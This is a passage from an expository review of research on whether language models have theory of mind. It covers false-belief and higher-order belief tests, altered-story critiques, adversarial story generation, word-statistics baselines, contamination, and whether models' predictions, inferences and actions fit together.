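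To separate these, they changed the question to whether it was *more likely* that the speaker knew or didn't know. GPT-4 then answered correctly every time. But "didn't know" was the right answer for every story, so a model that habitually attributed ignorance would also have scored perfectly. The researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. The remark suggested that the speaker didn't know in one version, suggested that they did in another, and left it open in the third. GPT-4's answers shifted in the right direction in the first two versions, as people's did. In the open version, GPT-4 said it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. LLaMA2-70B's answers did not differ between the version that implied knowledge and the open version, so its perfect score had probably come from a habit of attributing ignorance.

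These follow-ups are the best evidence in the study for the defenders' view, because they could have counted against it. They suggested that GPT-4 could draw the inference in the test where it scored worst, and the same method discredited LLaMA2's best result. Strachan and colleagues are more cautious than some who cite them. They conclude that GPT-4's behaviour is consistent with reasoning about minds, and they expect the process behind it to differ from the human one.

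### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Stories about what one person thinks another wants a third to believe are rarer in books than stories with one mistaken character, so a model that answers questions about them correctly is less likely to be repeating something it has read. For *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) wrote seven stories about matters such as infidelity and rivalry at work, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about plain facts. They count the reader's thought as the first order, so a second-order statement concerns what one character thinks, and a sixth-order statement adds four more levels. They compared the probabilities that five models gave to "true" and "false" with 29,259 answers from people in Britain, each of whom judged a single statement.

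| Order | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 4 | 73% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 82% | 77% | 98% |
| 6 | 93% | 71% | 82% |
| All | 89% | 84% | 90% |

Flan-PaLM is Google's PaLM model with further training to follow instructions. Without that training, PaLM scored 59 per cent. The training may have taught the model something about minds, but it seems at least as likely that it helped the model apply an ability it already had to the test questions.

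The paper's abstract reports that GPT-4 exceeds adults at the sixth order, but that difference was not statistically significant, while people's lead at the fifth order was. Street and colleagues counted people as having answered a statement correctly if more than half of those who judged it were right. The 90 per cent is therefore a majority-vote score, and a typical individual may well have done worse.

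*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) raised a more serious problem, that a question about nested beliefs may not require following each one. Suppose a question asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as somebody put it in the fridge, the answer is the fridge, and nobody has to work through the chain. The paper counts how many different events in the story are needed to settle the successive steps of such a question. By that count, no statement in the test by Street and colleagues goes deeper than three, and the sixth-order ones average two. A language model did the annotation, so single judgements may be wrong, but the gap between six and two is wide. GPT-4 read long sentences about minds about as well as a crowd of adults did, but the test didn't establish whether it could follow six separate perspectives.

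### Where the models of 2026 stand

You and colleagues also built a test in which every step of a question depends on a different event. In September 2026 they gave it to four recent models, which had to answer without reasoning first. On average the models got 73.5 per cent of the one-step questions right and 20 per cent of the four-step ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol fell from 92 to 32.5 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 69.5 to 16. When the models could reason before answering, they averaged about 60 per cent on four-step questions about the prose stories.

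People found the questions hard too. Twenty participants averaged 6.7 per cent on the four-step questions. The sample was small, and the participants, unlike the models, could not look back at the stories, so the scores don't allow a fair comparison between people and models. But failing such questions cannot show that a model lacks theory of mind, because by that standard the participants would lack it too.

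A score from one answer format is a poor guide to what a model can do. On the prose stories, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34 per cent when it answered in its own words and 92 per cent when it chose from seven options, while GPT-6 Sol gained only three points from the options. The options may have let Claude eliminate wrong answers without following the chain, or Claude may have been able to follow the chain all along but failed to express the result without them.

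Models have a better record on breadth than on depth. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions based on 46 kinds of psychological task, again without any written reasoning. Models from mid-2023 scored around 50 per cent, while the best from late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, scored above 80. On the types of task already used in earlier tests for models, most questions now have average scores above 90 per cent, so these types can hardly distinguish one good model from another.

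The main exception was perception, such as working out what somebody sees from where they are standing. The median score was about 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Human experts agreed with one another on all of these questions. A model may have to work out much more geometry from a written description than a person who can picture the scene, so the failure could lie in spatial reasoning, though knowing what others can see is a large part of knowing what they believe.

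Games provide another kind of evidence, because no book contains the right move against an opponent who adapts. In the game of employee and employer, Sohail and colleagues found that GPT-5 earned about as much as people, without being told to predict the opponent first. They also had people and models play a version of rock-paper-scissors against three computer opponents. The simplest did not take the player's reasoning into account, and the other two modeled it in increasing depth. People earned somewhat less as the opponents became more sophisticated. GPT-5 earned more than people against all three, and its lead grew with the opponents' sophistication. However, each prompt listed the last ten rounds, which people had to remember, so some of GPT-5's lead may come from better records rather than better insight into the opponent.

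*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a cooperative game, with less even results. Two players run by the same model each had a profession and had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. When only the first player knew the other's profession, its best choice was the word that fitted the second player, who couldn't know which word fitted the first. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose this word almost every time, while most of the other 13 models, nearly all of them much smaller, did so in 20 to 30 per cent of games. When neither player knew the other's profession, the best choice was a common word unconnected with either profession. Even Gemini struggled with this unless the prompt told it to think about what its partner knew. Rocca and colleagues had used the same Gemini model to write the word lists, which may have helped it, and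 they tested no people.

The scores still support the claim that models do worse than people in some areas of written theory-of-mind tests, mainly perception and, for models that answer without reasoning, long chains of separate perspectives. They no longer support that claim for written tests in general.

### Why some philosophers would count this as the real thing

Even if the remaining gaps close, someone might object that the model only behaves as if it understood what Nadia believes. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind reply that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning what causes it, how it combines with other states and what it leads to. On this view, attributing a false belief to Nadia means being in a state that arises from learning that she missed the move, combines with the information that she wants her sunglasses, and leads one to expect her to go to the drawer. If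 something in a program plays that role, then the program, whatever it is made of, attributes a false belief to her.

For a functionalist, test results are evidence that the right kind of state is present, but they do not settle whether it is. Block's machine, which finds its replies in a list, would give all the right answers without containing anything that plays the role functionalists require, so a functionalist can deny that it has theory of mind.

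Dennett set a less demanding standard. He held that a system really has beliefs, in the same sense that people do, if what he called the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. To take this stance is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In one of his examples, a player who knows nothing about a chess computer's program can predict that it will move its queen out of danger by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the threat. On this view, a model attributes beliefs to the characters in a story if a tester can reliably predict its answers, in unfamiliar stories as well as familiar ones, by assuming that it has worked out what each character knows.

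*AI and World Models* (2026) treats the intentional stance as a source of error. Humans instinctively see a mind in anything that can hold a conversation, and on this account the instinct misleads them about chatbots. That is a good reason to distrust first impressions, but it doesn't refute Dennett, whose condition was that the predictions come true, however naturally people make them.

Kosinski also responds to a more famous objection from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined an English speaker in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The person produces perfect Chinese without understanding any of it, and Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand either. Kosinski agrees that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks the person is more like a single nerve cell than a whole network. He imagines replacing every cell in a Chinese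 speaker's brain with a tiny room whose occupant follows rules to pass on the right signals. No occupant understands Chinese, but the whole does everything the brain did, and he would credit it with understanding and theory of mind. A single room has neither, so these abilities must appear somewhere between one room and a full replica, and a language model also lies somewhere in that range.

The argument rebuts the view that no arrangement of simple parts could have theory of mind. It cannot show that language models do have it, and Kosinski leaves that question to the reader. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a more modest position, crediting current models with substantial "functional understanding" in limited areas but not with humanlike understanding, which draws on experience. It recommends asking which tasks a model can reliably perform. Defenders lose little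 by accepting this, because they need not claim that a model is conscious or feels anything for Nadia.

### Whether a test for people is a test for models

A test can measure an ability in people and something else in a model. The mirror test, for example, can show self-recognition in a child but not in a robot programmed to react to red dots. Defenders overlook this possibility when they begin by arguing that either models have theory of mind or the tests don't measure it in people. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the dispute over Kosinski's results as one about construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure in the group that takes it.

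Some evidence suggests that models can do well on tasks children master late and worse on tasks children master early. Children learn early that a person who has looked inside a box knows what is in it, and only later that people can hide their feelings. Tong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored 96 per cent on hidden emotions but 62 per cent on the much simpler link between seeing and knowing. Psychologists can judge a child's general level from a few results because success on a late task normally implies success on the earlier ones. They can't do this for a model, so it is misleading to say that GPT-4 reached the level of a six-year-old.

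Defenders can give up the comparison with children's ages and still claim that passing the tests shows a real ability. An uneven profile shows that a model acquired its abilities in a different order, which is unsurprising because it learned from text rather than by looking into containers. Critics suspect that models have simply read too many similar stories, but Kosinski replies that exposure to stories is part of his explanation. Children also seem to learn about minds partly from stories and family conversation. He adds that a model that fails an altered story about a transparent container may do so only because it doesn't understand transparency.

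Street and colleagues concede more to the critics. They accept that tests made for people are riskier to interpret when given to a system with a different structure and history, and that a statistical shortcut could explain a high score. Like Millière and Rathkopf, they think an unfamiliar process can still count as the ability, as long as it is general and still works when the wording and the type of task change.

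This puts a burden of proof on both sides. The robot at the mirror is a convincing example because we know its rule and can easily name a test it would fail, such as one with a blue dot. Critics of the models likewise need to identify a particular shortcut and a story on which it gives the wrong answer. Defenders have to accept the result if somebody finds such a story and a capable model gets it wrong for no other apparent reason.

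## The case that models follow patterns in the stories

In nearly every published story about a moved object, the person who was out of the room looks in the wrong place. A program trained on enough of these stories can learn that ending without learning anything about belief. Critics think language models have done roughly this. They argue that the models get the right answer from familiar plots and word statistics, and succeed only when a new story resembles the old ones. Some compare the models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up hints from its owner.

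If a model gets a story right by following the usual plot, it should give the same answer when one detail changes so that the character knows something different. A model that works out what characters know should change its answer.

### A see-through bag of popcorn

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made changes of this kind to two of Kosinski's stories and gave them to GPT-3.5, the best model Kosinski had tested at that point. In one story, Sam reads the label "chocolate" on a bag of popcorn that she can't see into. Asked to complete "She believes that the bag is full of", GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99 per cent. Ullman then made the bag out of "transparent plastic, so you can see what is inside". Sam can now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" 95 per cent and "popcorn" zero.

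Three more changes to Sam's story also led to wrong answers, as did four changes to the story in which Mark moves John's cat from the basket to the box.

| Change to the story | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | chocolate, 95% |
| Sam cannot read | nothing in particular | chocolate, 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told Sam that it holds popcorn | popcorn | chocolate, 97% |
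| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | chocolate, 87% |
| A glass chest and a clear plastic box replace the basket and the box | box | chest, 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket and then on the box | box | basket, 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat to the box | box | basket, 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | basket, 99% |

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplication problems right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it would be silly to give it 99 per cent, because the failure suggests that it never learned a general method.

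Some of the eight failures are less clear than the table suggests. The cat stories kept a sentence stating that John doesn't know what happened in the room while he was away. In the phone version, that sentence contradicts the call, and a model that answers "basket" may be relying on it. The transparent bag story also gave a different result with another prompt. After reading that Sam was delighted to find the bag, GPT-3.5 was asked to complete "She loves eating", and it preferred "popcorn" by 58 per cent to 36. Ullman had first reported a failure here too, with the model preferring "chocolate", then traced it to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". An extra space would not change the answer of a reader who understood the story, so the error, if anything, supports the critics, though it also shows the risk of drawing strong conclusions from one answer to one prompt.

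### Whether the difficulty was the belief or the bag

The transparent-bag story also requires the reader to know that people can see through clear plastic. Kosinski defended his position by arguing that a model might fail such a story only because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tested several such explanations by adding the steps a model might be missing to the text, one at a time. They used 14 stories about transparent containers and collected 20 answers to each version of each story. A model that picked between the two contents at random would be right half the time.

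| What the text adds or changes | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at the container after reading the label | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |

Explaining transparency made no difference, so Kosinski's defence probably doesn't fit this case. GPT-4 mainly failed to infer that someone who looks at something recognises it. The version about the label is a useful control because it is just as long and also contains the word "recognises". It helped very little. GPT-3.5 reached only 54 per cent even with the sentence that helped GPT-4 most.

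Defenders can point out that the version GPT-4 passed is no closer to Kosinski's original stories than the versions it failed. Resemblance to familiar stories therefore can't fully explain its success. But the sentence that helped comes close to stating what the character believes. Understanding minds includes knowing that a person who looks at popcorn will recognise it, so a reader who needs to be told this lacks part of that ability. Pi and colleagues hold that GPT-4 did something more sophisticated than matching patterns but less robust than what people do.

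People can fail altered stories too. Strachan and colleagues gave stories of Ullman's type to 757 people and found that they failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did badly, as in the earlier studies. The researchers could not tell whether people and models had stuck to the familiar script or had overlooked a physical fact such as transparency. People and models may well have failed for different reasons, since a person can skim a story whose ending seems obvious, while a model processes every word. Even so, failing an alteration that ordinary adults also fail doesn't prove a lack of theory of mind.

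### The same changes on a larger scale

Eight altered stories are enough to prove that failures exist, but not to give a failure rate. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) therefore applied Ullman's changes to many more of Kosinski's stories, producing a set of 183 examples that included the originals and some true-belief controls. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 97.5 per cent on the original stories about moved objects. It scored 83.3 per cent when someone told the character about the move and 68.8 per cent when the question was about the person who moved the object. It scored zero when the containers were transparent or the object was on them instead of in them.

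An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did better on three of the four changes, scoring 93.8 per cent on questions about the mover, 71.4 per cent when the object was on the containers and 66.7 per cent when they were transparent. OpenAI's models seem to have learned the standard plot more firmly over time, but the older model's higher scores may only mean that it had not yet learned to answer by anyone's belief. In all four kinds of altered story, the character should look where the object really is, so a model that ignores beliefs and just names the object's location gets them all right.

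In a more revealing case, ChatGPT read a story in which Natalie and Michal are in a room. Natalie puts a ring in box A, then Michal moves it to box B, and nobody leaves. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. It apparently treated her as absent, as a character usually is in these stories. This is a single example, but the error is better explained by the model following a rule based on the usual plot than by a gap in its knowledge of physics.

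Shapira and colleagues also ran 15 models on six existing types of test. The highest score on any of them was 96 per cent, for questions about triangles and a circle that act like people. On faux pas stories, the best model answered all the questions correctly for 27 per cent of the stories, while a program that always gave the most common answer would have scored 30 per cent. On ToMi, a large set of computer-generated stories about moved objects, GPT-3.5 got 70 per cent of a sample of questions right overall, but only 46 per cent of those about false beliefs. The models generally did better on older tests, either because researchers keep making the tests harder or because the old ones were in the training text.

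Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general. This standard is too strict, because the people who failed Strachan's altered stories would not have theory of mind either. Shapira and colleagues concede that the transparent-container task requires physical knowledge that a blind baby would presumably lack too. Their more modest conclusion, that these models' abilities were not robust, is much easier to accept. It applies to models from 2023 and earlier, none of which were reasoning models.

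### A program that looks for hard stories

Researchers who alter stories by hand can test only the changes they think of. *Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories a given model will get wrong.

ExploreToM first has a language model propose a setting with characters, rooms and objects. It then builds a bare plot from a fixed list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move or change an object, or tell others about it privately or in front of everyone. After every action, rules written by the researchers update the facts and each character's knowledge. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is outside, the program records that the apple is salted, that Beth knows this and that Anne doesn't. A character can also watch in secret, or be distracted by a phone and miss an event without the others noticing. The program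 takes its questions and answers from these records, so no language model decides which answers are right. In a check of 100 questions, human answers agreed with the program's 99 per cent of the time.

To find hard plots, the program extends many unfinished ones, three actions at a time, and gives each unfinished plot *s* a cost:

f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here *g* is the share of questions about the plot so far that the target model answers correctly. The experimenter also sets conditions for the finished story, such as how many people it must involve. The program tries 50 random continuations of the plot, and *h* is one tenth of the share that fail to meet these conditions. The program explores plots with the lowest *g* + *h* first. If GPT-4o answers 4 of 10 questions about a plot correctly and 10 of the 50 continuations fail, the sum is 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42. A plot on which it answers 7 of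 10 correctly has a sum of at least 0.7, so the program explores it later. This method, called A* search, therefore favours plots that the model already gets wrong and that can still meet the experimenter's conditions.

In December 2024, Sclar and colleagues reported accuracies as low as 9 per cent for GPT-4o and 0 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Each figure is the model's lowest result among 18 groups of stories, which differ in the actions they allow. GPT-4o's best result was 77 per cent. On a random sample of 1,000 questions about beliefs, drawn from the stories chosen to be hard for each model, GPT-4o got 61 per cent right and Llama 57 per cent. The sample included questions about what one character thinks another knows, which the search was not designed to make hard. A program picked the stories because the models failed them, so these figures don't show how often the models err on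 ordinary stories.

Comparing two kinds of question is more informative. About half of the questions have an answer that depends on the character, such as whether Anne knows that the apple is salted. The others have the same answer for every character, so they can be answered just by tracking events. GPT-4o got 58 per cent of the first kind right but only 37 per cent of the second, and Llama got 49 and 31 per cent. If reasoning about other minds were the main difficulty, we would expect lower scores on the first kind. Guessing may account for some of the gap, since some questions need only a yes or no while others ask for a place. Still, the models evidently failed to track events in plots of up to 15 actions, which they would need to do to work out what each character knows.

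### What the statistics of words can explain

The critics who point to these failures also claim to know why the models succeed elsewhere. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (Trott, Michaelov and colleagues, 2026) explains how to test whether word statistics are enough to produce the right answers. The simplest method estimates the probability of "sugar" after "cream and" by counting how often "cream and sugar" occurs in a large body of text and dividing by how often "cream and" occurs. Counting doesn't work for phrases that never occur in the text. A language model can do better because it can learn that iguanas turn up in much the same contexts as snakes, and so predict "iguana" after "feed my".

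Suppose people say "drawer" more often when Nadia was away during the move. Psychologists would normally credit theory of mind, but the words about her absence may also make "drawer" a more likely continuation in ordinary writing. People might be relying on such patterns, which they have learned from reading and hearing language. To test this, a researcher gives the same stories to people and to a language model, then uses the model's probabilities to predict people's answers. If adding whether Nadia saw the move improves the prediction, word statistics, at least as this model has captured them, don't fully explain people's answers.

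Trott and several of the same colleagues had written 192 passages for this purpose in 2023. In one of their 12 plots, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. Each plot has 16 versions, because four things vary independently:

- David is either there when Marta moves the wine or out buying snacks.
- The last sentence begins either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David looks for the wine in the".
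- Either the garage or the fridge comes first in the passage.
- Either the garage or the fridge comes last before the final sentence.

The passage mentions each place twice. A program that always names the first place, or always the last, gets only half the answers right.

Trott and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much of the variation in people's answers between passages they could explain. Factors such as the order of mention explained about 3 per cent. Adding GPT-3's probabilities raised the figure to about 33 per cent, and adding the character's knowledge as well raised it to about 66 per cent. So GPT-3's probabilities partly predict people's answers, but they leave much of the effect of David's absence unexplained.

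In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (February 2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues repeated the test with 41 models whose weights are public. In 14 of them, the probabilities reliably depended on whether the character had seen the move, always in the right direction. The models averaged 56.4 per cent correct. The best, a version of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, reached 74.5 per cent, while 613 people, who completed one passage each, were right 82.7 per cent of the time. A model with ten times as many weights scored about 8 points higher on average. In a supplementary test, seven larger models all responded to what the character had seen, but they scored 57.8 to 73.4 per cent, no better than the best smaller model. Even after accounting for each model's probabilities, the character's knowledge still helped to predict people's answers.

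Both people and models also tended to name the original place more often after "thinks" than after "looks for", possibly because a speaker who says "David thinks the wine is in the garage" is often hinting that it isn't. The verb's effect was about as large in people as in a typical model, so people too could have learned it from language alone. The effect of what David saw was larger in people than in any of the 41 models.

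Critics who use the phrase "word statistics" usually mean that certain phrases tend to go with certain endings, but it can also mean everything a system can learn by predicting text. Trott and colleagues measure word statistics in this broader sense. A model might have learned to track who saw what because doing so improves its predictions, and its probabilities would still count. Their results therefore show how well these particular models did after training on text, but not whether the models' method is shallow. The results also don't cover the most capable closed models, which Trott and colleagues left out because their developers disclose so little about them.

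### When a small model loses track of the story

A model's wrong answer about David's belief may come from an error about David or an error about the story. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (June 2026), Rivière, Jones and Trott asked more questions about the 192 passages to find out which. They focused on OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, the best performer among the 41 models, because its developers have also published versions saved at many points during training.

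Marta moved the wine herself, so she always knows it is in the fridge. Yet after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", the model gave "garage" the higher probability. It favoured "garage" even more strongly if David had been away, although his absence doesn't affect what Marta knows. Rivière and colleagues then asked factual questions about the stories. The model did well on where an object was at the start and at the end, and on who had moved it. But when they asked who had put the object in its original location, the model consistently favoured the person who moved it later, as if Marta had stored the wine in the garage.

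This supports the reply that auxiliary demands can hide an ability, because nobody can work out what a character believes from a story they have mixed up. But critics can also use the result. David's false belief depends on his having put the wine in the garage. If the model can't report this fact but still answers correctly about his belief, it probably didn't work out the answer from what David did and saw. It may instead have learned several separate patterns, one of which is to name the old place after "thinks". This explanation fits well with the model's scores at the end of the main stage of training, which were above chance on false-belief passages with "thinks" and below chance on those with "looks for". (Later training improved the "looks for" scores.) A more charitable explanation is that the model may encode the fact about David but fail to use it because of a general bias toward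 Marta's name. Its next-word probabilities can't rule this out.

Results from versions saved during training are more favorable to defenders. Accuracy on where things were rose earlier and went higher than accuracy on beliefs, as expected if a model needs to understand a story before it can answer questions about the minds in it. Both size and the amount of training text mattered. Models of similar sizes from another family, Pythia, were trained on roughly a tenth as much text and stayed at chance whatever their size. The best models of 2026 are much more capable than OLMo 2, so its errors about Marta are weak evidence about them.

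### Contamination and training away

A model may score well because its training text contained the test questions or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says that GPT-4's training data probably included earlier theory-of-mind tests. Outsiders can seldom check, because most companies keep their training data secret. Shapira and colleagues looked for contamination indirectly, by comparing models' scores on the public questions of SocialIQa, a test of everyday social reasoning, with their scores on a second set that its makers have kept private. The scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly between the two sets, which neither proves nor rules out contamination.

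Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well on their newly written items as on the published ones. This is good evidence that word-for-word memory isn't the main explanation, but new items can reuse an old plot. Shapira and colleagues compare two of Kosinski's stories, one about a bottle of beer labeled as wine and one about a hard drive of audio files labeled as video. The two stories match almost phrase by phrase. If a model has learned the plot with blanks for the objects, changing the objects won't reveal that.

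Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for the habit of patching a model's failures with more training, which they compare to adding missing products to a multiplication table. Ullman anticipated this in 2023 and chose not to publish a program for generating altered stories, because developers could use its output as training material. In a footnote, he admits that the paper is probably "shooting future researchers in the foot" by printing its eight examples.

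Targeted practice can raise a model's scores considerably on some tests. Sclar and colleagues trained a small Llama model on 79,700 questions and answers from the ExploreToM program. The model's score rose from 68 to 95 per cent on ToMi and from 30 to 59 on Hi-ToM, a similar test with deeper nesting of beliefs. On FANToM, which has much longer texts, it stayed below 1 per cent. The model also did well on ExploreToM stories with more people and more actions than it had practised on, so it had learned something more general than a list of answers. But the 95 per cent on ToMi doesn't by itself show how much of the score came from practice on similar stories.

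The same doubt applies to the models of 2026. They score very high on the familiar types of task but much lower on the four-step questions that You and colleagues wrote, when they answer without reasoning first. Training that removed failures on the familiar tasks would produce this contrast, but so would the difficulty of four-step questions, which are hard for people too.

If critics count every failure against the models and attribute every success to training, no result could change their minds. Ullman accepts that future models may pass both the classic tests and the altered ones, but holds that doubt could still be reasonable, since what we know about how a machine came by its answers is also evidence. That is fair, but it makes naming a result that would count in the models' favour more important. One candidate is a model doing as well as people on unpublished kinds of alteration,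 in stories that spell out the physical facts. The model would need to have been last updated before the test was written. Critics could still call its method a pattern, but the pattern would have to be general enough to cover a character's knowledge in situations that no one had written about before.

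## The case that answers must fit together across inference, prediction and action

A pattern that works on new stories could still work in only one direction. A model might predict from what Nadia saw that she will look in the drawer, but fail to infer where a woman thought her sunglasses were from the fact that she walked straight to a drawer to get them. Or it might answer both questions correctly but, when it has to help a character, tell her something she already knows. Some researchers consider such mismatches the main evidence on whether a model has theory of mind.

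They take the word "theory" literally, to mean a causal model of how beliefs and desires together produce behaviour. Anyone who has such a model can use it to predict what Nadia will do, infer what she believes from what she did, and decide how to deal with her. A wrong model is still a theory, and answers that come from it should still fit together. For example, a visitor from another planet might think that people avoid whatever they want. The visitor would predict that Nadia will avoid the drawer and, on seeing her avoid it, would conclude that she thinks her sunglasses are there.

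A model's answers therefore don't have to match human answers. The most demanding of the three meanings of "has theory of mind" requires a process that is both theory-like and human, but this position requires only that the process be theory-like.

### Fruit and films

Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) applied the idea in an experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, reported in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. In their first scene, Jason stands in a corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason cannot see inside, but he has beliefs about what each one holds, which may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. He will go to one container and take something.

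Nine combinations of actual contents, nine of beliefs and three of likes make 243 versions of the scene. For each version, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket". They compared these with the answers of several simple programs. The most complete program combined Jason's beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking, and each of the others left something out.

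Under the fullest program, Jason should cross the room only if he thinks the basket holds something he likes and the box doesn't. This is true in 4 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and likes, so "box" is the right answer about 85 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's answers still matched this program better than they matched one that always answers "box", so it must have correctly predicted that Jason would cross the room in some of those 4 cases. Muchovej and colleagues take this as evidence that its predictions are coherent, meaning that they systematically combine beliefs, desires and costs.

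They then changed the story but kept its logic. Jason is at a foreign film festival where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can see only one. Action and romance replace apples and oranges, and waiting replaces walking. Every version of the first scene has an exact counterpart in the second, so a general theory should give matching answers. GPT-4o's answers again matched the fullest program best, but less closely than before, and the second-best match was now a program that ignores beliefs.

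The researchers also asked the questions in reverse. They told GPT-4o what Jason did and what he liked, and asked what he believed. In other prompts, they gave his beliefs and asked what he liked, or left out both. The table shows how well its answers about fruit predicted its answers about films, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two scenes | 95% interval |
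|---|---|---|
| What Jason will do | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| What he believes | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| What he believes and likes | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| What he likes | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

The last test concerned consistency within a single scene. If one causal model produces both the predictions and the inferences, Bayes' rule connects them:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

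Suppose Jason likes only apples and thinks the basket holds apples. A language model predicts that he will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he thinks the box holds only oranges, 0.1 if he thinks it holds only apples, and 0.1 if he thinks it holds both. If the three beliefs are equally likely initially and he does walk to the basket, the language model should put the probability that he thinks the box holds only oranges at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or about 0.82. If it gives 0.3 when asked directly for that probability, its predictions and inferences don't come from a single model of Jason.

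Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient check that doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. They put the belief or desire that GPT-4o had inferred back into the prediction task and checked whether GPT-4o then predicted what Jason had actually done. It fell short of near-perfect agreement on both measures and in both scenes. They conclude that its predictions are "unrelated" to its inferences, but imperfect agreement alone doesn't establish that.

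### How far the result reaches

Some of the low correlations may come from the scenes themselves rather than a flaw in GPT-4o. When Jason opens the box beside him, he reveals almost nothing about his tastes, because he would open it in most cases anyway. GPT-4o then has to rely on how many people like oranges in one scene and romantic films in another, and those numbers need not match. The scenes may not be equally inconvenient either, since many people would mind waiting an extra 85 minutes more than walking fifty steps. The correlation for beliefs, the subject of false-belief tests, was fairly high.

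GPT-4o is also an old model. Muchovej and colleagues tested its May 2024 version in November 2024, and it had to answer without reasoning first. They expect other models to fail too, because other researchers have found that such models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical regularities. Newer evidence on consistency is more favourable to models, but it concerns a model's own beliefs rather than those it attributes to somebody else. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a single hidden "belief" could account for all of a model's responses to 16 prompts that asked for different kinds of output or decision. It could for the most capable models, which scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result makes it less plausible that current models are generally incoherent across prompts, but only a repeat of Jason's two scenes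 would show whether they pass Muchovej and colleagues' test.

### Predicting rock and not playing paper

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) examine a different mismatch, between predicting what others do, which they call literal theory of mind, and responding well to it, which they call functional theory of mind. Psychologists rarely measure the two separately because they assume that a person who expects something will act on the expectation. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of a language model, and that most existing tests are therefore "broken" because they measure only literal theory of mind.

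Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that makes the same move every time. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner that always plays rock, a player can earn 1 point per round with paper. A player who chooses all three moves equally often earns (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0 points per round on average, 1 point less than the best possible play. The researchers call this shortfall "regret". Choosing at random is the safest strategy against an expert who might exploit any habit, but there is no reason to do it against a partner that has played rock 60 times in a row.

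The chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with 70 billion weights predicted its partner's move correctly 92.1 per cent of the time. If it had always played the move that beats its prediction, each wrong prediction would have turned a win into a tie or a loss, losing it 1 or 2 points. With 7.9 per cent of predictions wrong and an average of 1.5 points lost on each, its regret would have been about 0.12 per round, but it was actually 0.86.

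| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple program that learns from past rounds | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

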